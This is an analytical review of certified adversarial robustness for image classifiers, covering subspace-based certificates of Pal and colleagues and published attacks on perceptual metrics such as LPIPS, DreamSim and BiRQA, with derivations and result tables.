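Scale the images so that they all lie in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. Suppose some classifier has a robust risk of at most $\delta$ against changes of l2 size up to $\epsilon$. Then for at least one class there is a set $S$ that contains a share of at least $1-\delta$ of the class's images and whose volume satisfies

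$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le V e^{-n\epsilon},$$

where $V$ is the volume of the region in which the classifier returns that class.

The proof concerns the region that the classifier labels "goldfinch". A goldfinch photograph withstands every change of size $\epsilon$ only if the whole ball of that radius around it lies inside the region. The robust photographs are therefore in the part that remains after removing a layer of thickness $\epsilon$ along the boundary. In high dimensions, that layer contains nearly all of the region's volume. By the Brunn-Minkowski inequality, the remaining part has at most a fraction $(1-\epsilon)^n$ of the volume in $n$ dimensions, which is less than $10^{-46}$ for $n=1{,}024$ and $\epsilon=0.1$.

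Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might be concentrated on the same small set. Pal and colleagues prove that one exists if each class is concentrated on its own set and few of its images lie within $2\epsilon$ of another class's set. Their proof gives no practical way to find the classifier for real images, so they turn to a special case where they can build one.

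### Labels from the active training points

A linear subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin. In the special case, each class's images lie near their own low-dimensional subspace. Computer vision researchers have used this model to group photographs of faces taken under varying light. If the model holds, a new image is roughly a weighted sum of a few training images from its class.

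Let $s_1,\dots,s_M$ be the training images, written as vectors. For a new image $x$, the method looks for weights $c_i$ and an error $e$ that solve

$$\min_{c,e}\ \sum_i |c_i|+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|e\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x=\sum_i c_i s_i+e .$$

The sum of absolute values favours solutions with few non-zero weights, and $\lambda$ sets the price of an error. This problem has a dual, a second optimisation problem with the same optimal value but a different unknown, here a vector $d$:

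$$\max_d\ \langle x,d\rangle-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|d\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\langle s_i,d\rangle|\le 1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

The classifier and its certificate take four steps:

1. Solve the dual problem. The solution $d^*$ is the point nearest to $\lambda x$ among all points that satisfy the constraints.
2. Find the active training points, for which $\langle s_i,d^*\rangle$ is exactly 1 or −1. Only these can have non-zero weights in the sum that reconstructs $x$.
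3. Return the majority label of the active points.
4. Certify the region of inputs that have the same active points with the same signs.

The points that satisfy the constraints form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and the active training points identify the face containing $d^*$. Adding non-negative multiples of the active points (with their signs) to any point on that face gives an input whose nearest point in the polyhedron is on the same face. These inputs also form a polyhedron, and all of them get the same label.

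Suppose there are two training points, a bird at $(1,0)$ and an aeroplane at $(0,1)$, and $\lambda=2$. The constraints limit both coordinates of $d$ to between −1 and 1. For the input $x=(0.9,\,0.1)$, the nearest allowed point to $\lambda x=(1.8,\,0.2)$ is $(1,\,0.2)$. Only the bird's constraint is active, so the label is "bird". The certified region contains every input whose first coordinate is at least 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5. The largest ball around $x$ that fits in this region has a radius of 0.4, but the region extends without limit to the right, in the direction of the bird subspace.

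The certificate remains valid even if the data do not lie near subspaces. In that case the active points tend to have mixed labels, and the classifier makes more mistakes.

### The comparison on handwritten digits

Pal and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, using 10,000 training images and scaling every image to length 1. They compared it with randomized smoothing. To attack the smoothed classifier, they took gradient steps that raised its error and, after each step, moved the image back to the nearest point in the subspace classifier's certified polyhedron.

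The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the rate of random guessing, at an l2 size of about 0.06, and its empirical accuracy under the attack did so at about 0.4. The subspace classifier's label is constant inside the polyhedron, so its accuracy stayed at about 97%, the same as on unaltered digits. The test therefore shows that the polyhedra contain distant images that fool the smoothed classifier. An attacker who may leave the polyhedron can fool the subspace classifier too, and Pal and colleagues show examples.

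The figure of 0.06 also makes randomized smoothing look weaker than it is. Pal and colleagues estimated each label's probability from 100 noisy copies, while Cohen and colleagues had used 100,000. At the same 99.9% confidence, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of about 1.5σ with 100 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues replaced every photograph $x$ with a feature vector $\phi(x)$ and repeated the MNIST experiment on these vectors. They wanted a space in which small movements correspond to semantic changes, such as distortions of the image. They used two sets of features.

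One set is a 384-dimensional slice of LPIPS, the output of the third convolutional layer. The size matches AlexNet, whose third layer has 384 channels. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) reports that the full LPIPS vector for AlexNet has 31,872 coordinates on images of 64 by 64 pixels. At CIFAR-10's original 32 by 32, the same layers produce 5,760 coordinates, so the slice leaves out more than nine tenths of the vector, including the output of the first two layers. Two images can therefore be close in the slice but far apart in LPIPS distance.

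The other set is the 128-dimensional features used by SENet, the Self-Expressive Network, which groups images into subspaces without labels. They are probably the same features that *PMSSC* (2021), another subspace clustering paper, uses for CIFAR-10. Those also have 128 dimensions, and they come from a network trained to map images into a union of low-dimensional subspaces. The features fit that structure only roughly. When four clustering methods wrote each image as a combination of others, 23% to 46% of the weight fell on images from the wrong class.

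Pal and colleagues plot accuracy against the l2 size of the change in features, but give no numbers in the text. With both sets of features, attacks confined to the certified polyhedra reduced the smoothed classifier to random guessing, while the subspace classifier kept its accuracy. The subspace classifier was more accurate with the SENet features, which they attribute to those features fitting a union of subspaces more closely. They add that the LPIPS features agree better with human perception.

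The classifier is more accurate with SENet features than with LPIPS features, and more images are both correctly labeled and certified. However, it is less clear which visible changes the certificate covers.

The evidence for a trade-off between subspace structure and human agreement is weak. As on MNIST, the subspace classifier's label cannot change inside the polyhedron, so the gap between its two curves is a difference in ordinary accuracy. The two sets of features also differ in network, training and dimension, and comparing two cases can't show that the trade-off is general. Pal and colleagues report no human judgments for the slice, and Zhang and colleagues had tested LPIPS with all its layers.

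### Changing features and changing pixels

Pal and colleagues end their account of the experiment by leaving open "whether the perceptual representation is itself susceptible to small adversarial perturbations", that is, whether $\phi$ is excessively sensitive to small pixel changes. They mention Voráček and Hein's earlier feature-space certificates in the same sentence, but not the pixel attacks that had broken the earlier classifier.

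The notation in the appendix makes it easy to miss the gap between changing pixels and changing features. The changed features are written as $\phi(x+v)$, with $v$ no larger than $\epsilon$, which would mean changing the pixels by $v$ and then computing the features. But in the experiment the feature vectors themselves are the dataset, and the attack produces $\phi(x)+v$. For the toy extractor $(x_1,\,20x_2)$ and $v=(0,\,0.03)$, adding $v$ to the features moves them by 0.03, while adding it to the pixels moves the features by 0.6.

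An attack on features can also end at a vector that no image produces. Finding an image with features close to a chosen vector takes a separate search. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, approaching the average LPIPS vector of a dataset took 400 gradient steps on the pixels. Pal and colleagues did not run such a search, so the altered feature vectors on which their smoothed classifier failed may not correspond to photographs. Their subspace classifier assigned the same label to every vector in the polyhedron, but nobody knows which small pixel changes keep a photograph's features there.

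A search over pixels would have answered the question for their model. For each test photograph, it would look for a pixel change $\delta$, of at most 4/255 per value for example, that takes $z=\lambda\phi(x+\delta)$ out of the polyhedron certified for $x$. Write $T$ for the matrix whose columns are the active training points with their signs. If these points are linearly independent, $z$ determines the weights

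$$a=(T^\top T)^{-1}(T^\top z-\mathbf 1),$$

and it lies in the polyhedron exactly when no entry of $a$ is negative and

$$|\langle s_j,\,z-Ta\rangle|<1\quad\text{for every inactive } s_j .$$

These conditions are all linear in the features, so an attacker can backpropagate their gradients through the extractor to the pixels and change the photograph to move its features towards the nearest face of the polyhedron.

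The search should count how many photographs leave their polyhedron and how many change label. A photograph that leaves loses its guarantee, but most of its new active points may still have the right label. If many photographs left at 4/255, the features would be susceptible in the way that matters for the certificate. If none did, a stronger search might still find perturbations that move some out.

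The largest distance that a pixel change can move the features would be less informative here, because the certified region is a polyhedron whose boundary is closer in some directions than in others. In the bird example, the input stays in the region when moved 5 to the right but leaves it when moved up by 0.45.

### Later work on the question

*FS-IQA* (2025) relates noise added to the features to changes in pixels, though for a different task, predicting image quality scores. It does this through the largest singular value of the extractor's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. That value is the largest factor by which the extractor stretches very small changes at a given image. Computing it for the CIFAR-10 photographs would have been a quick first check on both feature spaces. A large value would reveal sensitivity, but larger changes could still have a big effect where the value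 is small, because the derivatives vary from image to image.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) extends the theory to attacks that change only a few pixels. Its certificates for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, apply directly to pixels.

In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, who also wrote the 2023 paper, state that all neural perceptual metrics are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They cite four papers by other researchers for this and do not test the 2023 model. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) likewise describes LPIPS and DreamSim as not robust. Neither 2025 paper reports how far small pixel changes move the 384-dimensional slice or the SENet features.

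Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure of change that needs no feature extractor. It compares a pixel change $\delta$ with the directions from the image $x$ to stored images $\tilde x$ of other classes:

$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,\tilde x-x\rangle,\,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde x-x\|_2^2}.$$

The measure is at least 1 for a change that moves an image halfway to a stored image of another class, and zero for a change of any size that moves it away from all such images. Its sensitivity also has a known limit, so if the nearest stored image of another class is 40 away in l2 distance, a pixel change of size 0.5 has a value of at most 0.025.

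Both this measure and DreamSim could admit most corruptions of 5,000 ImageNet photographs while excluding changes that turn one photograph into another of a different class. The 150 kinds of corruption included blur, noise and fog at different strengths. The comparison used no adversarial perturbations, so it doesn't measure how far an attacker could move DreamSim's features.

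## Attacks on LPIPS and other image similarity metrics

The pixel attacks on Voráček and Hein's classifier aimed to produce a wrong label and moved LPIPS features only as a side effect. An attacker can also target the metric itself by searching for an invisible change to an image that greatly increases its measured distance from another image. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS agreed well with human judgments on adversarial images, but they did not report searching for such changes. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, carried out the first systematic search, on LPIPS and more than a dozen other metrics, whereas earlier researchers had attacked only LPIPS.

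### Reversing a ranking

Ghildyal and Liu used triplets from Zhang and colleagues' 2AFC test, each made up of an original patch and two distorted versions. Five people had judged each of the 36,344 triplets in the validation set, and Ghildyal and Liu kept the 12,227 on which all five agreed. They scaled the patches from 256 by 256 pixels down to 64 by 64.

A metric ranks two distorted versions of an image by scoring each one's distance from the original. The attacker perturbs the version with the lower score until its score exceeds the other's. This flips the ranking, although people should still make the same choice. Ghildyal and Liu count flips because scores are not comparable across metrics. A 10% rise may be large for one metric and small for another.

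They used four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the score once and moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that raises the score. The amount grows in small steps until the ranking flips or it reaches 0.05. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient at every step. If $s(x)$ is the score of the perturbed image, each step is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.001\cdot\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla s(x_t)\bigr),$$

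and after about 30 steps the attack gives up, with no value changed by more than 0.03. These limits refer to pixel values between −1 and 1, a range two units long. A change of 0.03 is therefore 1.5% of the range, or 3.8 of 255 brightness levels, which is close to the 4/255 used in many other attacks. The FGSM limit of 0.05 is about 6/255.

The one-pixel attack needs only the metric's scores, not its gradient. It starts with many candidate changes, each giving a single pixel a new colour, then repeatedly mixes the candidates and keeps those that raise the score most.

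The fourth attack, stAdv, moves pixels instead of recolouring them. Each pixel $p$ gets a displacement $(u_p,v_p)$, and the attack minimises

$$50\left(\frac{s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{other}}+s_{\text{adv}}}\right)^2+0.05\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sqrt{(u_p-u_q)^2+(v_p-v_q)^2},$$

where $q$ runs over the neighbours of $p$, $s_{\text{adv}}$ is the score of the warped image and $s_{\text{other}}$ that of the untouched version. The first term falls as the warped image's score rises. The second penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently, so the image bends smoothly.

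### How often rankings flipped

The table covers the triplets on which the metric matched human judgments before the attack. SSIM is an older formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. WaDIQaM-FR and DISTS use neural networks, and DISTS compares summaries of the features over the whole image instead of position by position.

| Metric | Triplets | FGSM | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
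| Plain L2 | 9,750 | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 9,883 | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 10,191 | 87% | 99.9% | 31% |
| LPIPS-AlexNet | 11,303 | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS-VGG | 10,976 | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 11,158 | 27% | 21% | 67% |

Both versions of LPIPS agree with people more often than L2 or SSIM do, but PGD flips their judgments more often. PGD's changes to the images were small. Those against LPIPS-AlexNet had an average root-mean-square error of 1.3 brightness levels, or an l2 norm of about 0.57 on a 64-by-64 image.

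The PGD figures for LPIPS are not upper limits. When Ghildyal and Liu nearly quadrupled the step size and kept the same cap on the total change, the share of triplets flipped rose to 88% for LPIPS-AlexNet and 94% for LPIPS-VGG. For L2 it rose only from 24% to 25%, and FGSM with the same cap flipped exactly as many triplets. An attacker can hardly do better against L2, because it is known in advance that the best change pushes every pixel value away from the original's by the full amount allowed.

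The one-pixel attack reportedly flips more L2 rankings than PGD, which is hard to explain. A pixel has three values, so on a scale from 0 to 1 it can add at most 3 to the squared distance from the original. PGD can push all 12,288 values away from the original by 0.015 each, which adds about 2.8 even if the two images were identical, and about 10 if their values already differed by five brightness levels on average. One pixel should therefore flip fewer L2 rankings than PGD. Ghildyal and Liu may have let the pixel leave the valid range, or measured L2 in another colour space. If the pixel did leave the valid range, the 82% for LPIPS-AlexNet is also too high for real images.

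A small pixel change can reduce the LPIPS distance between two images that look different, as well as increase it between two that look alike. Ghildyal and Liu perturbed the version that was less similar to the original and tried to bring its LPIPS distance below that of the other version. PGD succeeded on 60% of the triplets on which LPIPS-AlexNet had agreed with people.

### Attacks made on one metric and used on another

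An attacker who can't query a metric may still fool it with changes crafted against a different one. To test this, Ghildyal and Liu ran stAdv on LPIPS-AlexNet, where it flipped 4,658 of the 11,303 triplets. They discarded images with a root-mean-square error above 3 brightness levels and then any whose warping they could see. This left 2,726 altered images to test on the other metrics.

Warping alone transferred poorly to most metrics, flipping 6% of triplets for LPIPS-VGG and 4% for L2. The strongest combination added 20 PGD steps, again computed on LPIPS-AlexNet, and flipped 43% for LPIPS-VGG, 33% for DISTS, 26% for SSIM and 12% for L2. It also flipped 39% for PIM, which was trained on consecutive video frames without human judgments, and 13% for the AlexNet version of ST-LPIPS, which Ghildyal and Liu had designed earlier to tolerate slight shifts between images. Each percentage is a share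 of the triplets on which that metric agreed with people before the attack.

A metric with a low transfer rate can still be sensitive to direct attack. WaDIQaM-FR had one of the lowest rates, 11%, yet PGD flipped nearly every triplet when it used that metric's own gradient. Direct PGD attacks also flipped 82% of ST-LPIPS's rankings at 64 by 64 pixels on triplets from PieAPP, another collection of human judgments. The transferred changes were aimed at the features of LPIPS-AlexNet, and another network may be sensitive to quite different changes.

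The 43% for LPIPS-VGG is more informative. Some pixel changes move the features of both AlexNet and VGG, even though the two networks have different layers and weights, so keeping the choice of network secret is not reliable protection.

### What a flip proves about the features

A flip does prove that the features moved, and by at least a known amount. Take the square root of the LPIPS score, so that it is a Euclidean distance between features. Let the closer version be at distance $a$ from the original and the other version at distance $b$. After a flip, the perturbed image is more than $b$ from the original. By the triangle inequality, the attack must have moved its features by more than

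$$b-a .$$

The argument about the certified images in Voráček and Hein's test also applies here, with the gap between the two versions replacing the certified radius.

The gap differs from triplet to triplet, and Ghildyal and Liu report only what appear to be averages. On the triplets where LPIPS-AlexNet agreed with people, the gap was 0.169 in the original squared score. If the two versions had scores of 0.16 and 0.33, for example, their distances would be 0.40 and 0.57, and a flip would require a movement of more than 0.17. But the triplets that flipped probably had smaller-than-average gaps. On the triplets where LPIPS-AlexNet disagreed with people, the gap was only 0.024, and PGD flipped 99% of them. These scores also include the learned channel weights, so the movements are not on the same scale as the 0.5 in Voráček and Hein's experiment.

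A high flip rate can thus come from features that move far or from small gaps. Plain L2 separates the two causes because its features are the pixel values. A pixel change of size 0.5 moves them by exactly 0.5, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 and every flip under L2 happens without amplification.

Ghildyal and Liu repeated the PGD attack on two more datasets. They took only triplets with a preference of more than 85% for one version from PieAPP. They used all 5,220 triplets from CLIC, an image compression competition, where the two versions can be nearly equal in quality. The table gives the share of flips at 256 by 256 pixels, again for triplets on which the metric and people agreed before the attack.

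| Metric | PieAPP | CLIC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain L2 | 6.1% | 99.5% |
| SSIM | 36.8% | 100% |
| LPIPS-AlexNet | 73.3% | 100% |
| DISTS | 3.7% | 87.0% |

L2's flip rate is 6% on PieAPP and almost 100% on CLIC, even though L2 cannot be more sensitive on one dataset than on the other. Ghildyal and Liu suggest that the gap between the two versions is larger in the PieAPP triplets. A flip rate therefore depends on both the metric and the triplets. DISTS, for example, looks robust on PieAPP but fragile on CLIC.

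Comparing metrics on the same dataset is more useful. On PieAPP, LPIPS-AlexNet flipped 12 times as often as L2, so a small pixel change moves its score much further relative to the gaps. For ranking images, the relevant quantity is this ratio of movement to gap, which does not depend on the metric's scale. Multiplying every LPIPS distance by ten would change no ranking. A feature-space certificate, however, has a fixed radius $r$, so its user needs to compare the movement with $r$.

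### Measuring the movement directly

For that comparison, the attacker should drop the ranking and maximise the movement itself:

$$\Delta_\epsilon(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2 .$$

This needs only one image and no human judgments. Repeating it over a test set would show, for each radius $r$, on what share of images a change of at most 4/255 can leave a feature ball of that radius. Dividing the movement by the l2 size of the pixel change would give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. As with any attack, the search may miss the worst change, so the true share could be higher. (It also has to start from a slightly perturbed image, because the squared distance has a gradient of zero at $\delta=0$.)

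Ranking attacks can miss large feature movements because they stop as soon as the ranking flips and count only movement away from the original. Suppose the original's features are at $(0,0)$ and the closer version's are at $(1,0)$. A perturbation that moves the closer version's features to $(0,1)$ moves them by 1.41, but their distance from the original is still 1, so the score does not change.

Some benchmarks report changes in score. Moscow State University's *MSU Metrics Robustness Benchmark* (2023) applies nine attacks to more than 40 image and video metrics. Since September 2024 it has included full-reference metrics, which compare an image with its original. The benchmark calculates the average gain in score, $f(x')-f(x)$, where $x'$ is the attacked image. To calculate a robustness score, it divides the largest change the metric's scale allows by the change the attack achieved, then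 averages the base-10 logarithm of this ratio over all images. A robustness score of 1 corresponds to a change of a tenth of the scale.

If the unperturbed image were its own reference, the gain in LPIPS would equal the squared movement of the features. With any other reference, the gain, like a ranking, can fail to reflect movement that keeps the features at the same distance from the reference. Averaging over images also obscures the largest movements, which are the most likely to take features outside a certified ball.

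### Whether the changes were invisible

Ghildyal and Liu assume that people would rank the attacked images as they had ranked the unattacked ones. They checked the size of the errors and themselves looked at the images, but did not ask anyone else to compare the attacked images. For stAdv, they rely partly on an earlier user study by the attack's inventors, which found the warped images indistinguishable from the originals.

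This is a minor weakness for the PGD results, because Laidlaw and colleagues had found that people seldom notice l-infinity changes of 4/255, at least in larger photographs. The changes also don't have to be invisible in the triplet design. All five judges had picked the same version, and a faint texture over it would be unlikely to make them prefer the other one. The assumption is weaker for the one-pixel attack, since a single pixel of the wrong colour can stand out in a 64 by 64 patch. In Ghildyal and Liu's printed example, the error of 1.38 brightness levels over the whole image corresponds to a change of about 88 levels in each colour of the altered pixel.

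A perceptual metric could replace human inspection in this check only if it were reliable on adversarial images. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures for its attacked images, including LPIPS and DISTS, because the measures can disagree on adversarial images and attackers can optimise against any one of them.

### Newer metrics under attack

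Recent benchmarks have concentrated on no-reference metrics, which judge an image's quality without an original. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 defences under 14 attacks, but only on nine no-reference metrics. The most recent results for full-reference metrics are in *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026), which reports attacks on LPIPS, the 2024 metric TOPIQ, and its own new metric, also called BiRQA. These attacks made changes of up to 8/255, about twice the limit in Ghildyal and Liu's PGD test.

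The table shows the percentage of Zhang and colleagues' triplets in which each metric picked the right version. Guessing would give 50%. C&W and AutoAttack use gradients, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. Square Attack uses only the metric's scores. The last row shows BiRQA after adversarial training.

| Metric | No attack | FGSM | C&W | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
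| LPIPS | 74.2 | 26.0 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 51.1 |
| TOPIQ | 78.4 | 35.8 | 32.0 | 34.1 | 54.2 |
| BiRQA | 79.4 | 40.5 | 35.0 | 37.6 | 57.1 |
| BiRQA, adversarially trained | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 69.0 |

The newer metrics do better than LPIPS here, but without special training all three fall well below guessing under the gradient attacks.

The improvement nearly disappears on KADID-10k, a set of 10,125 distorted images with human quality ratings. Gushchin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the metrics' scores and these ratings, which is 1 if both order the images the same way. AutoAttack reduced it from 0.89 to 0.24 for LPIPS, from 0.94 to 0.27 for TOPIQ and from 0.95 to 0.35 for BiRQA. Under FGSM, TOPIQ did slightly worse than LPIPS (0.52 against 0.54). Rank correlation has the same limitation as flip rates. An attack that raised every score by the same large amount would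 leave the order unchanged, and small uneven changes can reorder images with similar scores.

Adversarial training helped more than the newer designs did, raising BiRQA's correlation under AutoAttack to 0.60. In each training batch, Gushchin and colleagues attack half the images and leave the other half as "anchors". The training penalises the metric when an attacked image's score falls outside the range set by the two anchors with the nearest human ratings. They also prove a bound on the largest error in a batch,

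$$E\le\varepsilon+\eta+R\delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on the anchors, $\eta$ the largest difference in rating between an attacked image and its anchors, $R$ the range of ratings in the batch and $\delta$ the largest remaining penalty. With ratings from 0 to 10, an anchor error of 0.1, a difference of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.01, the error is at most 0.45. But $\delta$ comes from the particular perturbations that the attack found during training. A different perturbation of the same image could have a larger penalty, so the bound is not a certificate against all changes of up to 8/255.

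BiRQA would be hard to use for feature-space certificates even if it were fully robust. Its inputs include maps of the structural and colour differences between an image and its original, and it has no separate feature vector for a single image, so a ball in feature space can't be centred on one.

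## Attacks on DreamSim and the encoders behind it

DreamSim, unlike BiRQA, computes a separate feature vector for each image, so a certificate can use a ball around that vector. Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked DreamSim in two ways before building their own metric with a proven limit on sensitivity. One attack reversed DreamSim's choice between two images, and the other moved the feature vector as far as possible.

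### How DreamSim works

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how similar images are in pose, layout or number of objects. Such similarities lie between pixel-level distortions, such as blur, and differences of category. They used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets of images. Each triplet came from one prompt, such as "An image of a goldfinch", and one of its images served as the reference for the other two.

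People then chose which of the two variations looked more like the reference. Fu and colleagues ran ten rounds of judgments and dropped a triplet as soon as one person disagreed with the others. They kept the 20,019 triplets with at least six unanimous votes and named the dataset NIGHTS. If a metric ranks the other variation as closer to the reference, its ranking therefore conflicts with every human judgment of that triplet.

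DreamSim joins the features of three image encoders. DINO learned from images without labels, CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and OpenCLIP is an open-source implementation of CLIP. If $f(x)$ is the joined vector, the distance between two images is

$$d(x_1,x_2)=1-\frac{\langle f(x_1),f(x_2)\rangle}{\|f(x_1)\|_2\,\|f(x_2)\|_2}.$$

This cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

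The joined features agreed with people on 90.8% of NIGHTS triplets before any tuning. Fu and colleagues then tuned the encoders with the loss

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 0.05-(d_{\text{far}}-d_{\text{near}})\bigr),$$

where $d_{\text{near}}$ is the reference's distance to the variation that people chose and $d_{\text{far}}$ its distance to the other one. The loss is zero once the gap reaches 0.05. To avoid retraining the large encoders on so little data, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices amounting to about 0.67% of the parameters. Agreement rose to 96.2%. Neither the triplets nor the loss involved adversarial perturbations.

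### Reversing DreamSim's choice

Ghazanfari and colleagues perturbed only the reference image, which changes its distance to both variations. Their attack treats the two distances as the scores of a two-class classifier and searches for the perturbation that most increases the classifier's error. They used APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts the step size automatically. Ghildyal and Liu had perturbed one of the variations, which changes only one distance.

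The table gives the 2AFC score on NIGHTS in per cent.

| Metric | No attack | l2 0.5 | l2 1 | l2 2 | l2 3 | l-infinity 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.91 | 29.93 | 8.44 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| OpenCLIP | 95.45 | 72.31 | 42.32 | 11.84 | 3.28 | 7.89 |
| DINO | 94.52 | 81.91 | 59.04 | 19.29 | 6.35 | 14.91 |
| DreamSim | 96.16 | 46.27 | 16.66 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 2.24 |

A perturbation of l2 size 0.5 is very small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each value by about a third of one brightness level. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so saving the image would erase a change spread this thinly. An attacker could avoid this by changing about 16,000 values, or 11% of the total, by one level each. A perturbation of l2 size 3, spread evenly, still changes each value by only about two levels.

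*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* repeats the attack at l2 size 3 with nearly the same results: 0.9% for DreamSim, 0.3% for CLIP, 3.3% for OpenCLIP and 6.2% for DINO. It describes the three single encoders as versions Fu and colleagues tuned on NIGHTS. Their scores without attack also match those in the table, so the table's rows are almost certainly for tuned encoders too.

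DreamSim's score depended heavily on the attack. Ghazanfari and colleagues also tried a momentum iterative attack. At l2 size 2, DreamSim scored 52.69% under that attack and 0.93% under APGD.

### DINO's lead and the ensemble's weakness

DINO kept the highest score at every size, and Ghazanfari and colleagues offer no explanation. As with LPIPS, a metric can resist reversal because its features move little or because the gap between the two variations is large. Scale all feature vectors to length one, and write $v_{\text{near}}$ and $v_{\text{far}}$ for those of the two variations. To reverse the choice, the reference's features have to move by at least

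$$\frac{d_{\text{far}}-d_{\text{near}}}{\|v_{\text{near}}-v_{\text{far}}\|_2}.$$

If the gap is 0.05 and the two variations are at a cosine distance of 0.3 from each other, a movement of 0.065 is enough to close that gap. This is about 3% of the largest possible distance between two vectors of length one.

Part of DINO's lead probably comes from larger gaps. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, DINO scored 1.3% at l2 size 3 before tuning and 6.2% after, and the tuning loss directly widens the gaps. DINO had a slight lead even before tuning, since the untuned CLIP encoders scored 0.1% or less. Its training without labels may have contributed, but such training isn't a reliable protection. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that training without labels made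 classifiers no harder to attack than ordinary training with labels did.

More surprisingly, at l2 size 0.5 the tuned CLIP encoder scored 30% and the tuned OpenCLIP encoder scored 72%, although they have the same architecture and differ in the image collections they were trained on. Training data or other training details can therefore matter a great deal for the smallest perturbations. By size 3, both scores were below 4%.

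Joining three encoders might make attacks harder, because one perturbation has to work against all of them together. Suppose the three are equally sensitive, but to unrelated pixel changes, and their feature vectors have equal length. The joined similarity is then the average of the three similarities, and a small perturbation can move it only $1/\sqrt3$, or 58%, as far as it could move one encoder's similarity. The attacker would need a perturbation about 1.7 times as large for the same effect.

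DreamSim shows no sign of this protection. Its score at size 1 was 16.66%, while the worst of the three encoders scored 29.93% at half that size. An attacker who knows all three networks can follow the gradient of the joined distance and put most of the perturbation where it has the most effect. If CLIP's similarities shift far enough towards the wrong variation, they outweigh those of the other two encoders.

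The single encoders may also be more robust than the versions inside DreamSim. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* lists the separate CLIP and OpenCLIP encoders with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while all three encoders inside DreamSim use patches of 16 by 16. When its researchers tuned both sizes of OpenCLIP on NIGHTS, the 32-pixel version scored 0.9% at l2 size 3 and the 16-pixel version scored 0.0%. The difference is small, but it suggests that patch size could explain part of DreamSim's result.

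### Moving the features directly

For certificates, the more useful experiment is the one that ignored human choices. Ghazanfari and colleagues took 500 random ImageNet photographs and searched for the perturbation that moved DreamSim's features the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 1}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2 .$$

They then measured the DreamSim distance between each photograph and its perturbed copy. An unperturbed copy has a distance of 0. After the attack, the distance averaged about 0.6, though the attack changed each pixel value by an average of only two thirds of a brightness level.

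Ghazanfari and colleagues consider 0.6 a large distance. For images from the reversal attack, they looked for other images that were as far from the original in DreamSim distance as the perturbed copy was. These images had visibly different content, while the perturbed copies looked identical to the originals. The researchers judged this by eye, without a participant study.

The attack maximises the Euclidean distance between feature vectors, which also grows when a vector becomes longer. DreamSim's distance doesn't depend on length, so an attack that maximised the angle between the vectors could produce a mean DreamSim distance above 0.6.

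### From cosine distance to a certified radius

A feature-space certificate usually gives its radius as a Euclidean distance. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one,

$$\|u-v\|_2^2=2-2\langle u,v\rangle=2d,$$

so the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{2d}$. A cosine distance of 0.6 becomes $\sqrt{1.2}$, or about 1.1, and corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees. A certificate with a smaller radius does not cover a photograph perturbed that far. (Some papers use $\sqrt d$ as the metric, so a user has to multiply their radii by $\sqrt2$ before comparing them.)

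A certified radius above 1.1 is hard to reach. Suppose a nearest-prototype classifier has two prototypes at right angles. An image whose features match its own prototype is 45 degrees from the boundary, which is a Euclidean distance of 0.77. The label changes there, so no certificate for that image can have a larger radius. A perturbation of l2 size 1 moved DreamSim's features by an average distance equivalent to 66 degrees, or about 1.1 in Euclidean distance.

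The 0.6 is an average, so some photographs' features must have moved less. Since cosine distances can't exceed 2, we can conclude only that the features of at least 18% of the photographs moved by more than 45 degrees. The true share is probably much larger, because it could be as low as 18% only if those photographs' features had ended up pointing in the opposite direction. Features can also leave the certified ball without a change of label, as in the toy example with two pixels.

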